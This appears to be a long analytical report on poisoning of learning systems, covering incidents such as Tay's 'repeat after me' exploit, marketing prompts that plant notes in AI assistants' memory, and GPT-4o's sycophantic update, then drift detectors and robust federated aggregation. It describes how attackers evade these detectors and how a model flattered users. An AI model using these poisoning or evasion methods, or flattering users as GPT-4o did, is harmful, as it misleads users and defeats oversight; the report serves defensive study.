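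Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, which preserves an early version of the record, also says that several vendors labelled the variants as ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. It says the samples poisoned the data that machine learning models used to recognise this family. But the record doesn't compare any model before and after the samples were uploaded, and it contains no evidence of harm to customers or of the uploader's motive. Someone testing how scanners handle rewritten code would have left the same traces.

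### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to imitate the way young Americans chat, on Twitter and two messaging apps. According to CNN (2016), Tay was one central program that picked up new language from the people it talked to. In less than a day, it was praising Hitler and insulting feminists, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, according to the copy of its statement in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

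Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that reconstructed the day from tweets and 4chan posts, found a simpler mechanism than the usual account, in which hostile users taught Tay to be racist. Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". A 4chan thread began at 11:00, and users trolled Tay for hours without much effect. At about 16:50, someone discovered the phrase, and five minutes later instructions were on 4chan.

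The blogger first claimed that Tay stored these phrases and reused them in later conversations, but withdrew the claim the same day after finding no evidence for it. Without access to Tay's code, he couldn't rule it out either. According to MITRE's account, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, users skewed Tay's dataset with the "repeat after me" function. This account depends on Tay having stored and reused the phrases, which the blogger could not confirm.

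The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole in less than a day* (2016) looked through Tay's tweets, which by then numbered more than 96,000. Many of the nastiest repeated what users had told it to say, but some did not. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". An article in the AI Incident Database treats this reply as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language.

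That conclusion goes too far. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, and a program that combines phrases from a large body of text can produce such a sentence without any input from trolls. Tay's output also didn't shift steadily in one direction. Within 15 hours, it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also wrote "i love feminism now". To show that Tay learned, someone would need to compare its answers to the same neutral questions before and after the attack, or use Microsoft's logs to trace an answer to a particular user's message. Without such evidence, Tay clearly passes only the test of intent, not the other two. Most of its worst tweets required no learning, only a command that made it repeat text.

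A much smaller bot offers better evidence of learning. A developer quoted in Exploring Possibility Space reported that his chatbot became racist a day or two after he switched it on, and he traced the language in his logs to one hostile person. He left it running, and over the following months it learned from other people and became much less racist, though its racist remarks never stopped completely. The story is anonymous and nobody has checked it, and the hostile person may not have been trying to change the bot. The bot's recovery resembles the experiments in which clean data slowly dilute earlier poison.

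### A failure without an attacker

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that feedback can change a widely used model even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. The update reached all ChatGPT users by 25 April and made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of changes. During reinforcement learning, the company scores the model's answers with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings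 probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

The release tests didn't stop the update. Scores on the standard evaluations were generally good, and a small group of trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was also a weak check because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in it. The same would be true if attackers had supplied the training ratings, as long as the people in the trial liked the result.

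OpenAI took about two days after the model's release to conclude that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and the next day began a return to the previous version that took around 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This case meets the tests for learning and harm but not the one for intent. It doesn't show that a small group could have the same effect, because the effect came from the preferences of ordinary users across the whole service. Laboratory attacks have shown that a few hundred planted ratings can change a small model's answers on a narrow subject, but nobody has documented this in a commercial model.

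### Planted memories

The clearest recent attempts to make AI systems retain false or biased material come from marketing departments. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies intended to plant promotional notes in an assistant's memory. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

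A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, often explicitly for future conversations. In the most aggressive cases, it also includes a whole advertising text. Website owners need no technical skill, because a free software package called CiteMET supplies the code. Its promoters advertise the technique as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

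The wording of these prompts makes their purpose plain, but it is less clear whether they worked. Microsoft demonstrated the technique by getting a fictional website into an assistant's saved memories, but it counted only links, not how often people clicked them or how often memories changed. It reported that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its story of a finance chief who signs a bad contract after such an attack is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells tools for finding these links, so it has some interest in presenting the problem as serious.

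The figures have already changed in retelling. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in an international incident monitor, gives the number of companies as over 50, which is apparently the number of prompts.

MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both planted memories and instructions placed earlier in the same conversation. Only planted memories count as learning, because they remain after the conversation ends, but they affect only the user who clicked the link.

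### False pages that a model only reads

Reports that a chatbot has repeated false claims from the web are harder to classify, because the developer may have trained the model on pages containing the claims, or the chatbot may have found those pages while answering. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the second process, retrieval-augmented generation, which adds matching web pages to the model's input without changing the model.

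A few checks can help show whether an assistant learned a web page's false claim in training or picked it up later through web search or memory. If the developer finished collecting training data before the page appeared, the model can't have learned the claim from that page. If the claim disappears when web search and memory are switched off, retrieval or a stored note is the likely cause. If the model still repeats the claim, training becomes more plausible, though the model could also have made it up or learned it from another page. A link to the page in the answer shows that the assistant retrieved it, but the model may also have seen it in training.

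ATLAS contains an exercise that concerns training itself. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses whose content developers download later. Researchers found that some of the listed domains had expired and were for sale, so an attacker could buy them and replace the content. For ten popular datasets, the researchers could have bought enough domains to carry out a poisoning attack. The exercise shows that such an attack was possible, but not that anyone has carried one out.

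### Why the record is so thin

PromptRiskDB's May 2026 copy of the ATLAS entry on poisoned training data lists that exercise and only two incidents, Tay and the ransomware samples. Neither incident clearly passes all three tests. The whole catalogue is also small. MITRE accepted only 31 case studies between 2020 and May 2025, according to the security company Trend Micro, and these include exercises as well as attacks.

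One possible explanation is that successful attacks are rare. Attempts are not rare where anyone can contribute for free and attackers can gain commercially, since Google and Microsoft, which watch their incoming data closely, saw many. But retraining takes time and its effect is uncertain, while evasion, a misleading web page or a command like "repeat after me" works immediately. Attackers who have a choice would then mostly leave the training data alone, especially in systems that are hard to reach. None of the cases here involves an industrial detector like those in the poisoning experiments.

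Attacks may also look like ordinary decline. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from altered files was hard to assess because antivirus programs raise false alarms for many reasons. If this is the main explanation, investigations would probably start with symptoms that outsiders notice and then uncover much more, as Microsoft's did when complaints about printers led to the discovery of thousands of altered files. Most known cases would probably also be crude, as they are, because a subtle attack on a few users would cause no obvious symptom. According to an early version of MITRE's catalogue, preserved by Hack Liberty, machine learning systems in production have little or no logging and alerting, which would make subtle attacks even harder to find. But most known cases would also be crude if nobody were attempting subtle attacks. Operators could learn more by reviewing unexplained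 drops in performance for signs of coordination, such as the identical compile times in the ransomware samples.

Finally, companies may know of attacks and keep quiet. If so, cases should come out late, through former employees or after the problem is fixed, and often without details of the damage. The antivirus affair fits this pattern, since the attacks peaked by 2013 and the allegations appeared in 2015. So does Google's brief account of the Gmail campaigns, which leaves out their results. If companies are keeping quiet, reports should also increase when they can share them safely. MITRE (2024) launched a website for sharing AI incidents in September 2024. If it receives many more poisoning cases than the public catalogue contains, secrecy explains much of the gap. If companies use it regularly and still report almost none, either the attacks are rare or companies are missing them.

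## Can manufactured drift be told from natural drift?

If attacks on learning systems often look like ordinary decline, operators need a way to tell the two apart. The model should learn from new data when the world has changed, but if an attacker has faked the change, learning from that data completes the attack.

The table compares natural and manufactured drift. Every row describes a tendency and has exceptions.

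| | Natural drift | Manufactured drift |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | people, machines or markets change | someone chooses examples to mislead the model |
| Dependence on the deployed model | usually none | often strong, because the attacker aims at its weak points |
| Speed | gradual or sudden | whatever suits the attacker |
| Concentration by source | usually many unrelated sources | the accounts, devices or suppliers that the attacker controls |
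| Agreement with outside evidence | independent records show the same change | independent records usually show nothing unless the attacker forges them too |
| When the model adapts | errors on the new data fall and stay low | errors may appear elsewhere or later, or the attacker changes tactics |

The second row comes from research on evasion. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives three marks of adversarial drift: only the malicious examples change, the change depends on the deployed classifier, and the change makes that classifier perform worse. This fits criminals who probe a filter and then disguise their messages, but poisoning can lack all three marks. Yang and colleagues' attacker uploaded harmless programs to a malware platform. Blurred images and swapped labels damage a network even if the attacker knows nothing about it, and a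 backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost intact. Natural drift can also depend on the model. A shop's recommendations influence what customers buy, which changes the data for the next update.

The evidence in the last row arrives only after the model has adapted. An operator who waits for it has already let the model train on any poisoned data, and a dormant backdoor may cause no errors for months.

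### What no test on the data can show

Suppose a bank's fraud detector learns from card payments and counts a payment as legitimate if nobody disputes it within 60 days. One autumn, it starts to receive many late-night purchases of digital gift cards worth €200 to €300. Gift cards may have become a popular present, or a gang may be buying them with its own bank cards and paying the bills. If the amounts, times, shops and labels are the same, the detector learns to let such purchases through in either case. The gang can then buy gift cards with stolen bank cards.

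Checking the labels wouldn't help, because the cardholders did authorise the staged purchases and the data are accurate. These purchases differ from ordinary ones only in why they were made.

A better algorithm can't solve this problem. Let $P_N$ be the distribution of the whole stream under a natural change and $P_A$ its distribution under an attack. A test reads the stream and either raises an alarm or doesn't. For every possible test,

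$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P_N, P_A),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the attacker can produce exactly the stream that a natural change would, the distance is zero and the two rates are equal. A test that catches 90% of such attacks then also raises an alarm for 90% of the natural changes. Hu and Duan's impossibility result for continual learning rests on the same kind of indistinguishability.

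Real attackers rarely match natural drift perfectly, and small differences add up. If the examples are independent and each differs by a distance of 0.001, the distance for $n$ examples is at most $0.001n$. With 50 examples, no test can have a detection rate more than 5 percentage points above its false alarm rate. With 10,000, the bound no longer rules out a good test, so a long attack gives the defender more evidence.

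However, the defender would need to know $P_N$ to build that test, and a new shopping habit has no past data from which to estimate it. Many natural changes are plausible, and the attacker has to imitate only one of them. A small oddity in the gift card purchases could come from the gang or from the way people buy gift cards.

The operator therefore needs evidence from outside the stream about where the data came from or whether the change is real. Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence can change the probability of an attack. Suppose 5% of changes like this one are attacks, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 19. Data that both causes would produce equally often leave the odds unchanged. The bank discovers that most of the buyers opened their accounts in the same two weeks and share a few phones. If this pattern appears in 60% of staged campaigns and 2% of natural changes, it multiplies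 the odds by 30. They become 30 to 19, a probability of about 61%.

The bank could check whether the change is real by asking the shops if gift card sales have also risen among other banks' customers. A gang with a few hundred cards at one bank would hardly affect those figures.

Evidence counts as outside only if the attacker can't easily forge it. If the gang buys a separate phone for every card, the phones no longer expose it. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, including the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, recommends keeping a signed record of where data came from and every later change to it. Such a record can help identify who supplied poisoned data, but it can't show that a supplier was honest. The guidance similarly notes that signed information attached to media files gives context but doesn't establish that the content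 is true.

### Does an abrupt change point to an attack?

According to the same guidance, a gradual change is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt and dramatic one is more likely to be poisoning. The NSA and its partners reason that attackers often want a quick and significant effect on the model.

The rule would misclassify boiling-frog attacks as drift because the decline they cause is slow. The agencies' advice for drift includes regularly retraining on the latest data, and each retraining would advance the attack. The agencies also recommend cleaning the data before all training, whatever the cause of the decline, but an operator who has already attributed the decline to drift has less reason to look closely.

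Natural changes can also be abrupt. Within days, COVID-19 lockdowns in March 2020 changed how people in many countries shopped, travelled and worked. For a fraud detector trained on the previous month's data, several features would have changed dramatically at once, which is a sign of an attack under the rule. Two of the agencies' examples of natural drift can be equally sudden. If a data supplier switches from miles to kilometres, every recorded distance rises by 61% overnight. After a merger, employees start opening files they never used before, which a security system may wrongly flag as an intrusion.

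The rule can also lead an operator to examine the wrong update first. When accuracy collapses at the end of Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack, the operator would rightly suspect an attack. But they would probably start with the latest batch, which may contain only clean data, instead of the earlier updates that prepared the model for the collapse.

Whether a change counts as abrupt also depends on the time scale. A shift that takes eight hours looks gradual on an hourly chart and sudden on a monthly one.

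Even where the rule is right that attacks tend to be abrupt, most abrupt changes can still be natural. Suppose an operator notices 100 changes, of which 95 are natural and 5 are attacks. If a fifth of the natural changes and four fifths of the attacks are abrupt, the operator sees 23 abrupt changes, and only 4 of them are attacks. An abrupt change then has a 17% chance of being an attack, compared with about 1% for a gradual one. That difference is a good reason to investigate abrupt changes first. But if attackers learn about the rule and slow down, all five attacks will be among the gradual changes.

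The rule still helps in some situations. An attacker with brief access, such as a contractor in the last week of a job, may not have time to make changes gradually. Some natural processes can't change suddenly. The water level in a tank can't rise faster than the pumps can fill it, so a faster rise in the readings means a faulty sensor, a data error or an attack. An operator who keeps a list of known events, such as software updates, mergers and holidays, can quickly explain many abrupt changes and concentrate on the rest.

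Monitoring that would catch a fast attack also has some value against slow ones, because it forces attackers to go slowly. A long campaign takes more resources and gives the operator more time to discover it, but the slowness of a change is still no reason to trust it.

### A detector that learns to ignore poison

Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector on the assumption that a real change becomes more and more common in the stream, while an attack comes and goes and usually makes up a small part of the data. Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with one layer for the features of an example, one for its class and a hidden layer between them. It works in four steps:

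1. Train the network on recent examples, so that the hidden layer holds a compressed description of them.
2. Have the network reconstruct each new example and its label, and measure the error.
3. Average the error over a small batch of 25 to 100 examples and calculate its trend over a sliding window of batches.
4. Test whether the earlier trend helps to predict the later one. If it doesn't, signal drift.

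The error in the second step is

$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2 + \sum_k (y_k - \tilde{y}_k)^2},$$

where $x_i$ are the features, $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the tilde marks the reconstructed values. Suppose an example has the features 1 and 0 and belongs to class A. The network reconstructs the features as 0.9 and 0.2 and gives class A a probability of 80% and class B 20%. The error is about 0.36. If an attacker changes the label to B and the reconstruction stays the same, the error rises to about 1.15.

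As described so far, this detector would react to poison much as other detectors do. Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections to the network's training. The first reduces how much examples with extreme errors influence each update. The second gives every input a gate and a model of noise, and closes the gate when the input resembles noise more than data.

They tested the detector on the twelve data streams described earlier, with randomly flipped labels and with inserted false concepts. To measure robustness, they compare the accuracy on the clean stream, $M_0$, with the accuracy $M_l$ at attack level $l$:

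$$\mathrm{RLR}_l = \frac{M_0 - M_l}{M_0}.$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the result is 0.25. As mentioned earlier, the ranking contradicts this measure by treating the highest scores as best. The formula for combining the five attack levels is also faulty, because it gives each level a weight of one fifth and then divides the sum by five again. No result could therefore exceed 0.2, yet the published scores go up to 0.95. They probably show the share of accuracy that remained, averaged over the attack levels. In the example, that share would be 0.75.

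The table shows the scores interpreted that way, averaged over the twelve streams. The best existing detector compared recent errors with older ones using a rank-based statistical test.

| Attack | Labelled examples | Best existing detector | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | all | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| False concepts | all | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Flipped labels | 5% to 30% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
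| False concepts | 5% to 30% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The robust detector scored highest on every stream. Of its two protections, limiting extreme examples helped more against flipped labels, and the gates helped more against false concepts. Averaged over fully and sparsely labelled streams, the detector scored 0.58 against flipped labels and 0.35 against false concepts with neither protection, 0.71 and 0.48 with only the limit on extreme examples, about 0.65 and 0.60 with only the gates, and 0.76 and 0.70 with both.

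These scores measure the accuracy of the classifier that the detector serves. They don't show separately how often the detector accepted false drift or missed real drift. The attacks were also simple, using short false concepts that nobody had designed to evade this detector. An attacker who sustained a false concept for as long as a real one would satisfy the detector's assumption, and the network would start to learn the false concept. The assumption can also fail for real drift. If a bank gains a small group of customers with unusual habits, the detector might ignore their payments because they are rare and coherent, like a small false concept.

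### A second classifier that attackers can't probe

Attackers reveal something about themselves when they adapt to what they can learn by probing a deployed model. Sethi and Kantardzic use this in the Predict-Detect framework.

Classifiers that use every available feature have a weakness. Suppose legitimate web pages have two features and phishing pages have neither. If a filter checks both, a criminal who probes it for long enough learns to imitate both, and the new phishing page looks exactly like a legitimate one. If the filter checks only the first feature, the criminal can learn that it matters but can't learn anything about the second, which can still be used to identify the phishing page.

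Sethi and Kantardzic call the complete imitation of legitimate data "data nullification", a term from a 2013 paper by Kantchelian and colleagues. It is the limit described above in a different setting. Once malicious and legitimate examples are the same, retraining on the existing features can't separate them. Predict-Detect tries to keep attackers from getting that far:

1. Rank the features by how well they separate the classes, and divide them alternately between two classifiers.
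2. Let the first classifier give all the answers that users see, and keep the second one hidden.
3. Track how often the two disagree. If the rate departs from its normal level by more than three standard deviations, suspect an attack.
4. Have an expert label the next batch of examples. If accuracy has clearly fallen, retrain both classifiers on them.

The disagreement rate is a running average, $d_t = \lambda d_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)D_t$, where $D_t$ is 1 if the classifiers disagree on example $t$ and 0 otherwise. With a batch size of 500, $\lambda$ is 0.998. Suppose the classifiers normally disagree on 2% of examples, with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the alarm level is 5%. If half of the traffic becomes hostile and the classifiers disagree on 60% of the hostile examples, the average moves towards 31% and passes 5% after about 55 examples. If only 1% of the traffic is hostile, the average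 settles near 2.6% and the framework normally raises no alarm.

Each stream in the experiments contained 20,000 examples, half of them malicious. A simulated attacker probed the classifier from example 1,000 and attacked from example 10,000, using only disguises that the attacker's own substitute models consistently predicted would work. The table shows accuracy over the whole stream, averaged over ten runs. "Margin monitoring" is an earlier method by Sethi and Kantardzic that counts how many examples the classifier is uncertain about.

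| Data | No retraining | Margin monitoring | Predict-Detect | All labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing and ordinary web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Without retraining, accuracy was about 74%, which means that the classifier was right almost every time before the attack and then missed practically every malicious example. Margin monitoring never detected the attack, because the attacker avoided the region where the classifier was uncertain. Predict-Detect detected it on all four datasets and needed labels for only 2.5% of the examples.

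These figures are for a version that redivides the features after each attack. Redividing them improves accuracy but moves some hidden features into the classifier that attackers can probe. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an attacker could collect information over several rounds, though they knew of no such attack. A version that never moves the features was 85.4% to 97.4% accurate. In longer streams with five attacks each, it raised six or seven alarms on three of the four datasets, so a few were false.

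The expert can also use the disagreements to choose which examples to label. In a test on artificial data where 10% of the examples were malicious and the expert could label a tenth of a batch, random selection produced a sample that was 10% malicious. Preferring examples on which the classifiers disagreed raised this to 43%. The F-measure, which combines the share of malicious examples a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose from 0.72 to 0.86.

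Despite these results, the experiments don't show that Predict-Detect can tell manufactured drift from natural drift, because the legitimate examples never drifted. A new web design trend that changes some features of ordinary pages could also make the classifiers disagree. The expert's labels would then confirm that accuracy had fallen, and the framework would retrain, just as it does after an attack. Retraining suits evasion, because the system should learn the new disguise. After poisoning, retraining is safe only if the labels are trustworthy and the attacker hasn't planted a backdoor in correctly labelled examples.

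### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

The third detector looks for traces of how an attacker made the poison. In an accumulative attack, the attacker calculates each change to the data from the model's current parameters. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, found that such changes affect an older version of the model differently. They therefore give the same example to both versions and compare the answers. Their measure, called memorization discrepancy, is

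$$D\bigl(f(x;\theta_{t-k}),\; f(x;\theta_t)\bigr),$$

where $f(x;\theta_t)$ is the list of class probabilities that the current model assigns to the example $x$, and $\theta_{t-k}$ is the version from $k$ rounds earlier. In most experiments, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_j p_j \log(p_j/q_j)$, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.

Suppose an older model gives a clean picture of a cat an 80% probability of being a cat, and the current model gives it 90%, with the rest going to a single other class. The discrepancy is about 0.04. An attacker alters another picture so that the current model gives "cat" only 30%, while the older model gives it 70%. The discrepancy is now about 0.34. An operator who looks only at the current model's 30% can't tell whether the picture is poisoned or just difficult.

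Zhu and colleagues simulated Pang and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10. Clean and poisoned images had similar discrepancy scores when the model versions compared were only one pass through the data apart. The scores separated much more clearly when the versions were 20 passes apart. Both groups' scores grew with the distance between versions, but those of poisoned images grew faster.

They also compared poisoned images with images from a different source, which is closer to the question of natural drift. They showed pictures of house numbers from SVHN to a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. These pictures were unlike anything in the training data but were not designed to exploit the current model. The age of the earlier version affected the discrepancy less for these pictures than for the poisoned images. An operator could therefore test suspicious data against several saved versions and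 see how quickly the discrepancy grows with the version's age.

This is the most direct evidence here that a detector can separate the two kinds of change, but it covers only one easy case. House numbers are unrelated to the model's task, so neither version has learned about them. In natural drift, the current model has often started to learn the new data while the older one hasn't. A spam filter trained for a month on a new kind of invoice will score it differently from last month's version, so the discrepancy between versions could also grow with the age of the comparison model. The test would need trials on streams where the model is adapting to a real change during the attack.

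Zhu and colleagues use the measure in a defence that corrects suspicious examples instead of discarding them. It changes an example slightly in the direction that lowers the model's error, to undo the attacker's change. Doing this to every example would hamper learning from clean data, so the defence uses the discrepancy to choose which ones to correct. They report that the defence made models more robust on several benchmarks.

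Pawlak and colleagues' 2025 activation test and Hu and Duan's 2026 comparison of consecutive updates also look at how a model changes. Neither depends on the attacker having used the current parameters. But an unusually large change in the model could also come from a real shift in the data, so these tests are less likely to distinguish poisoning from sudden natural drift.

### Attackers who know the detector

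All three purpose-built detectors rely on some difference between an attack and natural drift. For example, an attacker may send poison in short bursts, adapt only to visible features or design the poison for the current model. An attacker who knows what a detector looks for can try to avoid it.

An attacker can respond to the Boltzmann machine by making a false concept last longer, and to Predict-Detect by copying whole legitimate examples instead of changing only the features that affect the answer. Copying whole examples isn't always possible, because a phishing page has to collect the victim's password, but the gang with the gift cards could do it easily. If the defender compares model versions, the attacker can search for poison that affects the older version in the same way. This search requires old parameters, which a participant in federated learning could have kept. The attacker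 can also use cruder poison that isn't designed for any particular version, such as wrong labels or staged purchases.

These are arguments about what should work, but experiments on other defences partly support them. Yang and colleagues' malware attack could evade a classifier and its drift detector at the same time, though the most effective changes depended on which detector the operator used. Guo and colleagues adapted their latent backdoor to two defences, which then barely weakened it.

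Making an attack hard to detect can also limit the damage it does. With settings that made it hard to detect, Hu, Sun and Zheng's poisoning attack on world models did less harm in four of five tasks than overwriting the parameters directly.

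## How robust can a learner be made without stopping it from learning?

An operator who can't reliably tell an attack from natural drift can still limit how much any new data changes the model. But the limit applies to legitimate data too, so it slows the model's response to real change.

### What a limit costs

A running mean is the simplest example. After each new value $z_t$, the learner moves its estimate $\theta_t$ a tenth of the way towards it:

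$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1\,(z_t - \theta_t).$$

A clipped learner follows the same rule but counts any gap larger than 1 as 1, so no single value can move the estimate by more than 0.1. This is equivalent to training with a robust loss, which grows linearly for large errors instead of quadratically. The table compares the two learners in the absence of noise, with both starting from an estimate of 0.

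| Event | Unclipped learner | Clipped learner |
|---|---|---|
| True value jumps to 10 | covers 90% of the distance in 22 steps | 90 steps |
| True value jumps to 100 | covers 90% of the distance in 22 steps | 900 steps |
| One poisoned value of 1,000 | estimate moves by 100 | estimate moves by 0.1 |

Clipping makes the poisoned value a thousand times less harmful, but the learner takes about 4 times as long to follow the smaller jump and 41 times as long to follow the larger one. If the true value keeps rising by more than 0.1 per step, the clipped learner never catches up.

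An attacker can still move the clipped learner by supplying many poisoned values. Suppose the true value stays at 0 and a share $v$ of the values are poisoned, all of them very high. The estimate settles where the pulls from the poisoned and genuine values balance, at $v/(1-v)$ times the clipping limit. This is Kloft and Laskov's traffic limit, with the clipping limit in place of the detector's radius. An attacker who supplies more than half of the values can move the estimate anywhere.

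Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate this kind of trade-off for attackers who watch the learner and adapt at every step. In their model, each new data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, and the attacker may choose any point within a permitted range. They compute an upper limit on the average harm that any such attacker can do. They then choose the learner's settings to minimise

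$$\text{error without an attack} + \kappa \times \text{limit on the harm},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ puts more weight on security. In tests on image classification with 1% to 5% poison, three kinds of attack always did less harm than the calculated limit.

The limit allows for an attacker who knows the defence, which few other methods do. But Bose and colleagues can compute it only for running means and linear classifiers. They also assume the clean data always come from the same distribution, so their calculation doesn't measure how quickly the learner would follow a real change.

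### Combining updates robustly

In federated learning, the server can limit each participant's influence by changing how it combines their updates. Suppose four honest participants want to change a parameter by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and an attacker sends 100. The average is 20.2, but the median is 0.3, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops the highest and lowest values. A third rule, Krum, uses one participant's whole update, the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

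These rules assume that most participants are honest and that honest updates resemble each other. When honest updates differ, the rules can fail even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a network on handwritten digits, half of which belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. ("Byzantine" participants may send anything, through malice or malfunction.) With the median or Krum, the network learned only the two most common of the ten classes. A system that keeps learning would have the same problem if a real change began with a few participants. If 10 of 100 hospitals started to see a new disease, the median would suppress their updates as it would an attacker's.

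An attacker who knows the rule can also send a small change every round that stays within the normal variation between honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule that looks at each round in isolation can fully correct for this. They instead average each participant's updates over time before combining them. Suppose honest updates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker always pushes by 0.5. The random variation hides the push in one round, but averaging 100 rounds reduces that variation to 0.1, a fifth of the push. The server then applies centred clipping, which limits how far each participant's average can pull the result away from a reference point, much as in the running-mean example.

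This remedy works only if the attackers keep the same identities. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no method is certain to reach the best solution if different participants can be malicious in each round. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) tests an attacker who knows the defence. The attacker uses the averaged update, which the server sends to all participants, to get around centred clipping. The attack also worked against trimmed mean. The same paper proposes an improved defence.

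More recent results don't settle which rule is best. In the *SpectralKrum* (2025) experiments, a version of Krum averaged only 26% to 28% accuracy across the attacks, less than the simple median. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues argue that the older rules are good enough if the server first makes the updates more alike. Their method, FoundationFL, finds the highest and lowest value of every parameter, selects the participant's update farthest from both extremes, and adds several copies of it. The server then takes the median or trimmed mean of all the updates, including the copies. They report that this outperformed existing methods across six datasets and 12 attacks.

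Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rule and every participant's update but can't see the added copies. This is doubtful, because anyone who knows that much can work out which update the server will copy. Two attackers could also exploit the selection. If five honest participants send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and two attackers send 50 and 100, the median is 0.4. But 50 lies farthest from both extremes, so the server copies it, and once it adds four copies the median becomes 50. This is a calculation for a single parameter, not an experiment, but it suggests that the server should limit the size of updates before selecting one.

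The attackers' share can also vary from round to round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the median, trimmed mean and Krum all depend on the attackers' share of the participants active in that round. Krum's usual guarantee requires at least $2f + 3$ active participants if $f$ of them are malicious. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks ten at random. In about 11% of rounds, at least four of the ten will be malicious, which is too many for Krum's guarantee. In about 2.5% of rounds, at least half will be malicious, and the median fails too. Attackers who can choose when to take part could increase their share by waiting until few others are active.

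### Rejecting data that make the model worse

Robust aggregation compares updates with each other. An operator can instead test an update's effect directly with a trusted reference set, a collection of examples with verified answers that the data stream can't alter. Nelson and colleagues proposed such a defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), in 2008 along with their attack on SpamBayes. The operator trains one model with a new example and one without it, compares them on the reference set, and rejects the example if it does too much harm.

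*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adapts the idea to whole updates. The server builds the shared model with and without each participant's update, measures the error of both versions on 100 trusted examples, and removes the updates that increase the error most. With 100 examples, the error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, so the server may miss smaller effects. A variant measures the loss instead, which also reflects changes in the model's confidence.

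An attacker who knows about RONI (Reject on Negative Impact) can spread the damage over more examples. If the operator rejects any example that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, 200 examples that each lower it by 0.05 could lower it by 10 points in total, if their effects add up. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested RONI against poison designed to have little measurable effect. RONI missed most of these examples. A version that also checked the attacker's intended target caught more, but still missed most of them. The paper concludes that it is difficult to manually set a threshold that protects adequately against targeted poisoning. A backdoor is even harder to catch this way because it has almost no effect on trusted examples that lack the trigger.

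The trusted set also limits learning. In the earlier spam example, a fraud campaign turned the word "invoice" into a sign of spam. If the trusted messages date from before the campaign, training on correctly labelled examples of the fraud makes the filter less accurate on those messages, so RONI may reject the data the filter needs. The operator has to keep adding recent examples to the trusted set, and each addition gives the attacker another chance to get poisoned data into it.

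*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that an operator with plenty of trusted data could train on those alone and wouldn't need the defence. It left open whether a small trusted set could stop attackers without also rejecting unusual clean data. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) warns that many defences assume a clean set is available, although stealthy poison can get into it unnoticed.

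### Splitting the data and voting

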